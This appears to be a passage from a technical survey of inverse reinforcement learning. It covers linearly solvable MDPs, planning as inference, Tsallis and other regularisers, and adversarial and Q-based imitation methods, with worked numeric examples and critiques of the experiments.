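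Linearly solvable problems are closely related to the soft Bellman equations. Suppose each action leads to a single next state and p is uniform over the n(s) possible next states. Then KL(u‖p) is log n(s) minus the entropy of u, so the controller is a soft-optimal agent with α = 1, V = −v and reward r(s) = −q(s) − log n(s).

### Fitting values instead of costs

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, infer the costs from a list of observed transitions (sₙ, s′ₙ), which need not form complete trajectories. Their method, OptV, takes the passive dynamics as known and finds the v that minimises the negative log likelihood

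L(v) = Σₙ [v(s′ₙ) + log Σₛ′ p(s′ | sₙ) exp(−v(s′))].

This is a linear function plus logarithms of sums of exponentials, so it is convex in v. It remains convex if v is a weighted sum of features. The Bellman equation then gives the cost directly:

q(s) = v(s) + log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)).

Because OptV fits the values themselves, it never has to plan, whereas methods that fit a reward plan again after every change of weights.

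For example, suppose uncontrolled traffic at a junction splits 50/50 between a main road M and a detour D, but a driver takes the main road on 80% of trips. Then

0.8/0.2 = ½ exp(−v(M)) / (½ exp(−v(D))), so v(D) − v(M) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

If both roads lead straight to work, the detour itself costs 1.39 more than the main road. But if uncontrolled traffic already split 80/20, we would infer no difference in cost from the same trips. An error in the passive dynamics therefore causes an error in the inferred costs.

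### When the cost is unique

Dvijotham and Todorov state that the policy uniquely determines the cost and value functions in linearly solvable problems. In an ordinary MDP, any function of the state can be the soft value for a given policy, because the reward can depend on the action and be adjusted to keep the policy the same. In a linearly solvable problem, the cost of each transition is known and the remaining cost depends only on the state, so changing the difference in v between two possible next states changes how often the controller goes to each.

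This reveals differences in v only between pairs of states that can follow the same state. So, as with state-only rewards in a deterministic MDP, chains of such pairs must connect all the states. Then v is unique up to a constant, which cancels in q. The junction example does not meet this condition. The trips show that the detour costs 1.39 more than the main road, but adding 5 to the cost of both roads would leave the driver's choices unchanged. The condition is easier to meet when the system can stay where it is for a step, because each state then forms such a pair with every state it can move to.

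### Speed, and the choice of features

Dvijotham and Todorov compared OptV with three earlier methods on grids with obstacles, where each action reached the intended square 90% of the time. The grid problems were ordinary MDPs, so they first had to be approximated with linearly solvable ones. OptV was the fastest at every grid size. Fitting the costs directly, which here is equivalent to the 2008 maximum entropy method, gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. OptV's inferred policy had an expected cost 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on the largest. Two of the earlier methods recovered the optimal policy exactly but did not recover a cost function.

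A second test was to balance a simulated pendulum. OptV's policy was indistinguishable from the optimal one, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for another. This comparison favours OptV, since the pendulum problem was built to be linearly solvable, and the other methods had to divide the possible torques into a grid, which had only 10 points for Abbeel and Ng's method.

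These tests used exact transition frequencies and a separate value for every state. On a related pendulum task with 12,000 sampled transitions, estimating a separate value for each state gave poor results. A version of OptV that used ten features and adjusted their positions and shapes to the data recovered the value function quite accurately.

Levine and Koltun object that good value features are hard to construct and do not carry over to new domains. A penalty for being close to a wall makes sense in any room, whereas the value of a position depends on the whole layout. In their experiments, the value-function method, OptV, could not generalise the reward well to parts of the state space without demonstrations, even though they had given it the true penalty on actions, which it cannot learn.

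Dvijotham and Todorov anticipated the objection, arguing that other methods have the harder feature problem because they need features for the costs and also some way to represent values or policies when they plan. This is a fair reply to methods that plan with approximate value functions, but not to Levine and Koltun's, which uses the shape of the reward near each demonstration and never computes a value function. Inferring costs from fitted values also magnifies errors. If every value is within 0.1 of the truth, the inferred cost of a step can be wrong by up to 0.2. For a hundred-step trip with a total cost of 5, an error of 0.2 is small compared with the total but four times the average cost of a step.

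OptV also assumes that the agent can set its own transition probabilities. Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, remove this assumption while keeping the convexity. Their agent chooses only actions, with probability proportional to

ρ(a | s) exp(−Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)),

where ρ collects terms that are already known. The average of v is linear in the weights on its features, so the negative log likelihood is again convex and fitting it requires no planning.

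On a simulated pendulum, their method took 40 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes for a maximum entropy method and 25 minutes for a maximum causal entropy one. It also recovered the cost more accurately. But the demonstrator in this test looked only one step ahead, as the fast version of their method assumes. The other two methods assume a demonstrator who plans further, so the test does not show how the three methods would compare on ordinary planning tasks.

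### Planning as inference

The formula for u⋆ implies that an optimally controlled trajectory in Todorov's problem has probability p(τ) exp(−Σₜ q(sₜ)) / z(s₀), where p(τ) is its probability under the passive dynamics. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derive this in one step by writing the expected total cost as the KL divergence between the distribution of controlled trajectories and the weights p(τ) exp(−Σₜ q(sₜ)). This divergence is smallest when the two are proportional. Finding the best control then means computing probabilities in a known distribution, so the many approximate methods for that task can also be used for planning.

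They demonstrated the benefit on a game in which hunters on a grid could each catch a hare alone or cooperate in pairs to catch a more valuable stag. With 10 hunters on 400 squares, there are about 10²⁶ joint positions, too many for exact planning. Belief propagation, an approximate method that passes messages between related variables, still found sensible plans. When control was penalized heavily relative to the reward, every hunter went for a hare. When the penalty was small, they hunted stags in pairs, except for hunters too far from a stag to reach it in time. But the algorithm needed more iterations as the penalty shrank, and sometimes did not converge.

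In 2006, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey had used inference in a different way, which Kappen and colleagues describe as treating rewards as events with probabilities and alternating between computing messages for a fixed policy and improving that policy. Their approach allows any reward on states and actions, but it needs repeated passes, while Kappen and colleagues' method needs one. If the reward event can occur only at a random time step, which is t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the probability of the event is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return. Maximising this probability therefore gives an ordinary optimal policy, with no entropy bonus.

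The version most common in reinforcement learning, which Levine sets out in the 2018 tutorial, uses exponentials of rewards. It adds a binary variable Oₜ at each step, with

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

Rewards must be at most zero for this to be a probability. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them achieves this and is harmless if every trajectory has the same length. Start with an agent that acts uniformly at random, and condition on Oₜ = 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule,

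P(τ | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ P(s₀) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)),

which is the trajectory model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that planning and inverse reinforcement learning become two queries in the same model, one for the actions given the reward and the other for the reward given the actions.

The conditioning works like a filter on many runs of the random agent, keeping each run after each step with probability exp(r). Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of −1 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and −4. Of 1,000 runs, 500 take the sure reward, and about 184 of these survive. Of the 500 that gamble, all 250 that receive 0 survive, but fewer than 5 of the 250 that receive −4 do. Gambles therefore make up 58% of the survivors, and 98% of the surviving gambles received 0. The trajectory model favours risky paths because the filter selects runs by the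 reward they received, whether it came from a good decision or good luck.

### Keeping the true dynamics

Levine's remedy is to approximate the conditioned distribution by one that an agent could actually produce. Let P_π(τ) be the trajectory distribution of policy π under the true transition probabilities, and P₀(τ) that of the random agent. Because the logarithm is concave,

log P(every Oₜ = 1) = log Σ_τ P_π(τ) [P₀(τ) exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)) / P_π(τ)]
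≥ E_π[Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))] − T log |A|,

for T steps with |A| actions at each. The transition probabilities appear in both P₀ and P_π, so they cancel. What remains is the expected reward plus the causal entropy, minus a constant. The policy with the highest bound is therefore soft-optimal, and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equations. This is variational inference, in which one approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family.

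The gap between the two sides is KL(P_π‖conditioned distribution). In the gambling example, the log probability that a run survives is log 0.4385 = −0.82, and the highest bound is −1.38. No policy can close this gap of 0.56, because a policy cannot change the odds of the gamble. The best policy gambles 27% of the time.

The order of the arguments in the divergence matters. Minimising KL(conditioned distribution‖P_π) also keeps the true dynamics, but the resulting policy matches the action probabilities of the surviving runs, so the agent would again gamble 58% of the time.

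Fitting the dynamics along with the policy also brings the optimism back. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows this for a common approximation that treats the dynamics and the states as independent. The fitted dynamics then shift probability towards next states with high values. Researchers in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience that also treats planning as inference, face the same problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls it "optimistic inference". *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) adopts a correction from 2024, which adds an entropy term to penalise plans that rely on lucky outcomes.

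### Which formula fits which problem

The table applies both formulas to the gamble.

| | Controller can pay to change the odds | Odds are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an action | r(s, a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′ \| s, a) exp(V(s′)) | r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ \| s, a) V(s′) |
| Value of the gamble | −0.67 | −2 |
| Chance that the gamble turns out well | 98% | 50% |
| Probability of gambling | 58% | 27% |

A controller that can change the odds incurs a penalty of 0.60 for raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 98%, and still loses 0.07 on average from bad outcomes. The total is the −0.67 in the table, so the log-of-expectation formula gives this controller's true value. The formula overestimates the value only for an agent that cannot change the odds.

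Discounting illustrates the difference. Levine treats a discount γ as a probability 1 − γ, at every step, that the task ends with no further reward. With fixed dynamics and γ = 0.9, a future worth −10 is then worth −9. If one conditions on success instead, it is worth log(0.1 + 0.9 exp(−10)) ≈ −2.3, because in nearly all successful runs the task happened to end early.

According to Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter, a problem is linearly solvable only if anything the controller can do could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A motor with noisy torque can meet this condition because noise and control push the joint in the same directions. The control cost must also have the right form. In the continuous version, it is proportional to the squared control signal divided by the noise variance, so the same signal has a lower cost in a noisier system. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that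 many control problems have dynamics and costs that do not meet these conditions.

Many real tasks contain both kinds of randomness. A robot arm working beside a person can correct the noise in its own motors but cannot choose where the person moves. If the motor outcome m comes first and the person's movement e follows, the correct value of what comes next is log Σₘ p(m) exp(Σₑ P(e | m) V(m, e)), which averages V over the person's movements and then takes the log of the expected exponential over the motor noise.

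## Regularisers other than Shannon entropy

The exponential in the soft-optimal policy comes from measuring randomness with Shannon entropy, but most of the planning theory works with other measures too. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace the entropy bonus with a general penalty Ω on the action probabilities, called a regulariser. The agent maximises

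J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − Ω(π(· | sₜ)))].

The regulariser Ω can be any strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Setting Ω(p) = α Σₐ p(a) log p(a) gives the maximum causal entropy model, and setting Ω to the KL divergence to a reference policy gives an objective common in language model alignment.

### The general equations

Q(s, a) is still the reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states. The value of a state is the most the agent can get by choosing a distribution p over actions:

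V(s) = max_p [Σₐ p(a) Q(s, a) − Ω(p)].

This maximum, as a function of the action values, is the convex conjugate of Ω. The maximising p is both the policy and the gradient of V. If Q(s, a) rises by a tiny amount, V(s) rises by π(a | s) times that amount, because the agent gains it only when it takes a.

With Shannon entropy, V(s) is α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α) and its gradient is the exponential policy, as in the soft Bellman equations.

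The earlier proof that value iteration converges used only two properties of V: raising action values never lowers V, and adding a constant to all of them adds the same constant to V. Both hold for every Ω, so value iteration is still a contraction for γ < 1. The strong convexity of Ω makes the optimal policy unique. If Ω always lies between L and U, that policy's return is within (U − L)/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

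Feature matching also works with other regularisers. The dual E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ is convex for any Ω, and its gradient is still μ(π) − μᴱ, so only the planning step of the learning loop needs a new formula. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same framework to study learning when the agent cannot observe the full state.

### A sparse policy by hand

Tsallis entropy is the family k(1 − Σₐ p(a)^q)/(q − 1), which approaches k times Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. With q = 2 and k = ½ it equals ½(1 − Σₐ p(a)²), so the penalty is Ω(p) = ½ Σₐ p(a)², apart from a constant.

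Setting the derivative to zero gives p(a) = Q(s, a) − τ, where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the full solution is

π(a | s) = max(Q(s, a) − τ, 0).

Suppose two roads have values 0.6 and 0. Then (0.6 − τ) + (0 − τ) = 1, so τ = −0.2 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The exponential policy gives 0.65 and 0.35. A third road worth −0.5 would be below the threshold τ, so it would get probability zero and leave the other two unchanged.

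| Gap between two action values | Worse action, exponential policy | Worse action, sparse policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 |

*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains when an optimal policy can give an action zero probability. The slope of p log p falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so giving an action a little probability always increases the objective. The slope of ½p² is zero at p = 0, so a bad enough action gets zero probability. The same is true for every q above 1. With k = ½, the worse of two actions gets zero probability once the gap between their values reaches q/(2(q − 1)), which is 1.5 for q = 1.5 and 5.5 for q = 1.1.

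The quadratic penalty also reduces the problem of duplicate actions. At the fork with one path home on the left and ten identical paths on the right, the causal model predicts that people go right on 91% of trips. Under the quadratic penalty, n paths of value v are together worth v − 1/(2n), so the right side is worth 0.45 more and gets 72.5% of trips. Adding more copies could never raise this above 75%.

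*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes q as a parameter that adjusts policies from dense to sparse, and lists more stable learning and automatic pruning of bad actions among the reported benefits. Geist and colleagues' theory does not explain these benefits, because their bound on how errors build up during approximate planning is the same with and without a regulariser.

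### When the demonstrator takes an excluded action

If the demonstrator takes an action even once that the model gives zero probability, the likelihood of the whole dataset is zero. The weights fitted by maximum likelihood must therefore keep every demonstrated action above the threshold, so a single mistake by the demonstrator can limit how large the weights become.

Feature matching has no such restriction, and the two methods can give different weights. Suppose a driver passes two junctions on every trip. The quicker road saves one minute at the first, where the driver takes it on 90% of trips, and three minutes at the second, where the driver takes it on 95%. The only feature is minutes saved, which averages 0.9 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.75 per trip. Under the quadratic penalty, matching this average gives θ = 0.5. The model then predicts the quicker road on 75% of trips at the first junction and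 on every trip at the second. Its likelihood is zero because the driver sometimes takes the slower road at the second junction. Maximum likelihood requires 3θ < 1 so that this choice has positive probability, and gives θ ≈ 0.31. With Shannon entropy, the two methods would give the same weight.

### Maximum causal Tsallis entropy

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, maximise the expected discounted sum of ½(1 − Σₐ π(a | s)²) subject to feature matching. They prove that the problem is concave in the occupancy measure and that its solution is the sparse policy. They also prove a worst-case guarantee, with the Brier score in place of log loss:

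½ Σ_b (1[b = a] − π(b | s))²,

where a is the action taken. A forecast of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.04 if the likelier action occurs and 0.64 otherwise. The loss never exceeds 1, even if the forecast ruled the action out. The sparse policy therefore has the lowest worst-case Brier score among forecasts, although its worst-case log loss is infinite if the demonstrator may take an excluded action.

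The standard random-utility interpretation does not apply to regularisers other than Shannon entropy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) relies on the equivalence between Shannon entropy and independent Gumbel utilities, which always produce the exponential policy. For two actions, the sparse policy instead corresponds to random utilities whose difference is uniform between −1 and 1.

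For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians whose weights come from the sparse formula. The Tsallis entropy of such a mixture has a closed form, which rewards the policy for keeping the Gaussians apart. The Shannon entropy has no closed form and must be estimated from samples. (A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so this version excludes unneeded components but not actions.)

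On a task with four goals and 300 demonstrations, the method earned about the same return as a Shannon version with the same number of Gaussians, but learned to reach more of the goals. On four simulated robots with 4 to 25 demonstrations, it had the highest returns on three as the number of demonstrations grew, and tied with the Shannon version on the fourth. The two versions differ in both mixture weights and entropy, so the comparison does not show which one helped. The demonstrator for the four-goal task was also trained with a Tsallis bonus, which favours the method.

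### Recovering a reward

Geist and colleagues showed how to construct a reward for any Ω by finding action values for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal and then subtracting the discounted value of the next state. They acknowledged that this is not very practical, since it requires the transition probabilities and a formula for V.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a solution that needs neither. Write Ω′(a) for the derivative of Ω with respect to π(a | s). Their reward is

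t(s, a) = Ω′(a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Ω′(b) + Ω(π(· | s)).

The last two terms are the same for every action and make V zero in every state, so there is no future value to subtract. Shannon entropy gives the log-policy reward, log π(a | s). The quadratic penalty gives π(a | s) − ½ Σ_b π(b | s)². For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 0.46 and −0.14, which recovers the gap of 0.6.

An agent with reward t minimises the expected discounted sum of

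D(π‖πᴱ) = Ω(π) − Ω(πᴱ) − ∇Ω(πᴱ)·(π − πᴱ),

where πᴱ is the demonstrator's policy. This is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far Ω(π) lies above the straight-line approximation to Ω at πᴱ. It is the KL divergence for Shannon entropy and half the squared distance for the quadratic penalty. *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same reward.

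Potential shaping still preserves the policy under any Ω, but Jeon and colleagues did not prove that it accounts for all the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that it does if the gradient of Ω grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Shannon entropy meets this condition. The quadratic penalty does not, so if a driver never takes one of two roads, the gap in value between them could be 1 or 100. The formula for t gives 1, the smallest gap consistent with the behaviour.

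In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the Shannon result to general state and action spaces. A change to the reward leaves soft-optimal behaviour the same exactly when, with the change itself treated as the reward, every action the policy takes in each state has the same expected return as the policy's average there.

Even when shaping is the only ambiguity, a reward recovered from a limited number of demonstrations can transfer badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct two environments that only just pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test. The agent's actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. Both demonstrators are nearly optimal under a reward with the wrong sign, but optimising that reward leads to poor behaviour in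 a third environment. They therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with a graded measure, based on angles, of how much the transition probabilities differ.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Jeon and colleagues turned their formula into an adversarial algorithm. They first tested it with five regularisers on a single choice among four actions. When the demonstrator took the actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the algorithm recovered t under all five. When the probabilities were 0, 0, ⅓ and ⅔, an ordinary reward network failed on the two actions that never occurred. A network that represents the reward through a policy succeeded, because the policy's probabilities have to sum to one.

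The next experiment used 1,000 demonstrations of an agent moving in eight directions towards three targets. Both networks imitated the demonstrator about equally well, but new agents matched the demonstrator more closely when trained on the reward learned by the policy-based network.

On four simulated robots with 100 demonstrations each, they compared q = 1, 1.5 and 2. The imitators matched the demonstrator's return on three robots but did not match it on the fourth within two million steps. In most cases, q = 2 brought the policy closest to the demonstrator's and q = 1 left it furthest away, even when closeness was measured by KL divergence. But new agents trained on the learned rewards did not closely match the demonstrator on these tasks. The robot results are therefore evidence that the choice of Ω can improve imitation, but they do not show that it yields a reusable reward.

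### A separate temperature for each state

Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep Shannon entropy but multiply it by a weight μ(s) that depends on the state. This amounts to a separate temperature for each state:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)), and V(s) = μ(s) log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)).

The aim was to account for overlapping routes. In the example with three equal routes from A to B, two of which share a road to junction C, the direct route has probability 1/(1 + 2^μ(C)). This is 1/3 when μ(C) = 1 and 0.41 when μ(C) = ½. It is close to ½ when μ(C) is near zero, as expected if drivers see the two overlapping routes as one.

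Mai and colleagues fit μ(s) by maximum likelihood along with the reward, using features such as the number of roads that meet at a place. On 1,832 taxi trips over 7,288 road segments, this raised the log probability of the test trips from −566.4 to −523.4, or about 0.12 per trip. The share of trips that were at least 90% matched rose from 63.5% to 67.1%.

A test on a 25-square grid is less convincing. The log probability rose from −533.1 with the ordinary causal model to −241.9, but the ordinary model can represent the true reward exactly. With that reward, it would narrow most choices to two good actions and score roughly −300 or better. Its score of −533.1 therefore probably reflects a poor fit rather than a limit of the model.

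Their worst-case guarantee applies to a log loss weighted by μ(s). The guarantee cannot be used to choose μ, because a small μ makes the loss small regardless of the forecast.

### Does the choice of Ω change the reward?

Changing the regulariser sometimes changes only the scale of the reward weights. For the commuter who averages 18.8 minutes and 4.8 turns, the quadratic penalty gives the same four route probabilities as Shannon entropy. The weights on minutes and turns are equal in both cases, but each is −0.0083 with the quadratic penalty and −0.036 with Shannon entropy.

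In other cases the rewards inferred under two regularisers differ by more than scale. Suppose someone chooses among three meals with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Shannon entropy gives the meals values of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, while the quadratic penalty gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, up to a constant. Both rank the meals the same way, but they can lead a robot to different choices between the middle meal and a lottery with equal chances of the best and the worst. Under the Shannon values the lottery is worth −1.41, less than the middle meal's −1.20, so the robot orders the middle meal. Under the quadratic values the lottery is worth 0.35, more than the middle meal's 0.3, so the robot chooses the lottery.

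Geist and colleagues left open which regulariser suits which problem. Demonstrations from one environment cannot settle this if the reward is unrestricted, because the formula for t fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever Ω is. Recent statistical results, such as those of Belomestny and colleagues, assume entropy regularisation, so their error bounds do not account for error from choosing the wrong Ω.

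The choice of regulariser can be tested if the form of the reward is restricted. Suppose a driver's reward is proportional to minutes saved, and the driver takes the quicker road 60% of the time when it saves one minute. The exponential policy then predicts 77% when it saves three minutes and 88% when it saves five, while the sparse policy predicts 80% and 100%. Large differences in value are therefore the most informative, provided that the demonstrations include enough of them to reveal rare mistakes. Regularisers compared on held-out trips should all be scored with the same loss. Log loss becomes infinite if the driver takes even one action to which the sparse model gives zero probability, whereas the Brier score increases only in proportion to how often such actions occur.

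## Methods built on this likelihood

Most later methods keep Shannon entropy and change how they represent the reward or compute the gradient. The maximum entropy likelihood is a popular starting point for four reasons. Its gradient is the difference between two expectations, one over the demonstrations and one over the model's own behaviour, so it can be estimated from samples. The reward can be any function differentiable in its parameters. A demonstration with mistakes still has a positive probability. Finding the model's behaviour for a given reward is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, so progress on that problem also helps here. The expectation over the model's behaviour takes the most computation, and most of the methods below avoid or approximate it.

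### Neural network rewards

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the linear reward with a neural network. Each update still runs soft value iteration and a forward pass to compute the model's expected visits to each state, then subtracts these from the demonstrator's average visits. If the demonstrator averages 3 visits to a state per trip and the model averages 1.2, the error signal for that state's reward is 1.8, and backpropagation converts it into a gradient for the network's weights.

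One test of the network used a grid in which every square was red or blue. The reward depended on the colours of the agent's square and the eight around it. It was positive if exactly four of the nine were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this reward, because in such a sum turning a given square blue always changes the total by the same amount. The network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, although 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. A method based on Gaussian processes, which assumes that similar features have similar rewards, needed more demonstrations. On an easier grid, where the reward depended on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process method needed fewer demonstrations than the network.

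These results support the claims about flexible rewards and imperfect demonstrations, but only in small simulated worlds with known transition probabilities. Independent random actions are also the kind of mistake the model handles best.

### Importance sampling

A robot usually doesn't know its transition probabilities. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to do without them. They choose the trajectory distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that of a baseline policy u, subject to feature matching within a tolerance. To estimate the model's feature expectation, they run any convenient policy π, record the trajectories and take a weighted average of their feature counts, with weights

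w(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) ∏ₜ u(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ).

This is importance sampling, which corrects for drawing samples from the wrong distribution. The transition probabilities are the same in both distributions, so they cancel in the importance weights.

On a grid of 2,500 squares where moves succeeded 70% of the time, the method learned a reward similar to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 sampled trajectories. A maximum entropy method that first estimated the transition probabilities from samples did not learn that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues also simulated ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, using 10 recorded human movements as demonstrations. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate, though each policy search started near another human movement.

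The weakness is the fixed sampling policy. Suppose π and u are the same, and that 999 of 1,000 sampled trajectories have equal returns while the other has a return 8 units higher. That trajectory's weight is e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times that of each of the others, so it has 75% of the total weight in the estimate. The estimate is even worse if π never produces a good trajectory.

Guided cost learning, by Finn and colleagues, trains the sampler along with the reward. With a sampler of density q, the weights are exp(r(τ))/q(τ). They are all equal when q is proportional to exp(r(τ)), so the best sampler is the trajectory model itself. The algorithm repeats three steps:

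1. Sample a few trajectories from the current controller and add them to the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward by importance sampling, using the average density of all the controllers so far as q.
3. Improve the controller for the new reward plus entropy, with a limit on how far it can change.

The algorithm never has to solve the planning problem fully, because the weights correct for an imperfect sampler. The sample set must include the demonstrations. Otherwise, training can raise the likelihood without limit by increasing a flexible reward on the demonstrations while keeping it low on the samples. On a toy problem with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that they needed both the weights and the entropy term to recover the right distribution.

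They then tested the method on a two-armed PR2 robot, which had to place a dish in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The table shows success rates. The last column is for a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward.

| Task | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning | Guided cost learning, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
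| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Both methods used the same type of neural network and the same regularisation, so the first two columns are good evidence that the adaptive sampler helped. With a simpler reward, quadratic in its state, the robot never succeeded at pouring. But the fall from 84.7% to 34% shows that the pouring reward was reliable only near the behaviour seen in training. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases, which gives up the main advantage of learning a reward.

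Flexible reward functions also required extra assumptions. Finn and colleagues penalised rewards whose slope changed abruptly over time and favoured rewards that rose steadily during a demonstration. They still could not learn a reward directly from camera pixels, because too many rewards fitted the data.

### The adversarial form

A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce realistic samples and a discriminator to tell them from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to such a network with a special discriminator. The best possible discriminator is p/(p + q), where p is the density of the data and q that of the generator. Replacing the unknown p with the trajectory model gives

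D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. At that value, the loss has the same gradient in the reward parameters as guided cost learning's estimate of the negative log likelihood. The generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own samples, which equals

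E_q[log q(τ) − r(τ)] + log Z.

It therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, as the sampler in guided cost learning does.

Classifying whole trajectories works poorly in practice, according to Gleave and Toyer. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning instead classifies single steps, using the discriminator D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)). When training succeeds, D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a | s), a reward that does not transfer to new dynamics. To extract a more useful reward, the method writes f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keeps only g.

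The proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires a state-only reward and the chains of links described earlier. An ordinary grid fails the linking condition unless the agent can stay put. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move leads to a square of the other colour, so the links never connect the two colours. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot and Atari benchmarks meet the condition.

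### Matching visits directly

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* leaves out the reward altogether. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the causal model's constraints require the imitator to match the demonstrator's expected visits to every state–action pair. The reward is then just the list of multipliers on these constraints. Ho and Ermon proved that fitting a reward with a convex penalty and then training a policy on it is the same as minimising

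(distance between ρ_π and ρᴱ) − λH(π),

where ρ_π and ρᴱ are the occupancy measures of imitator and demonstrator, H(π) is the causal entropy, and the penalty determines the distance. Linear rewards with weights of length at most 1 give the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng used. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to their average. A discriminator trained on single steps can estimate it, so no one has to fit a reward and then plan with it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation with several agents, still uses this formulation.

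On nine simulated control tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator on a simulated humanoid, where copying actions directly never exceeded 60%. But Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task except a simple reaching task, where a weight of 0.001 helped slightly. Entropy helps choose among policies that match a few features, but when a policy must match the demonstrator's visits to every state and action, there are almost no policies left to choose among. These results are therefore little evidence for maximum entropy itself. The method also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the demonstrator from the true reward.

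### Fitting Q instead of the reward

*IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces two networks, one for the reward and one for the policy, with a single network for the soft values Q. The policy is exp(Q − V), and the soft Bellman equation gives the reward as Q minus the discounted average of V over the next states. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, so the search can run over Q instead. Putting this reward into the likelihood gives the objective

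E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)],

where the first expectation is over demonstrations. There is no inner planning problem and no contest between two networks.

The later values V cancel, as in the proof of the worst-case guarantee, leaving the discounted log likelihood of the demonstrated actions. If Q is unrestricted, maximising this likelihood amounts to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the actions as a classifier would and ignores the states they lead to. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that the full objective includes a penalty on the reward. This penalty makes the objective depend on the transitions.

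### Hidden assumptions about randomness

Some of these methods handle random outcomes correctly. Wulfmeier and colleagues present the trajectory model's formula, but their planning step averages V over the next states, so they fit the causal model. Generative adversarial imitation learning compares visits under the true dynamics.

Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning works in stochastic environments but is optimistic in the same way as the trajectory model. With a uniformly random baseline policy, it again gives the shortcut on the risky path a probability of one third.

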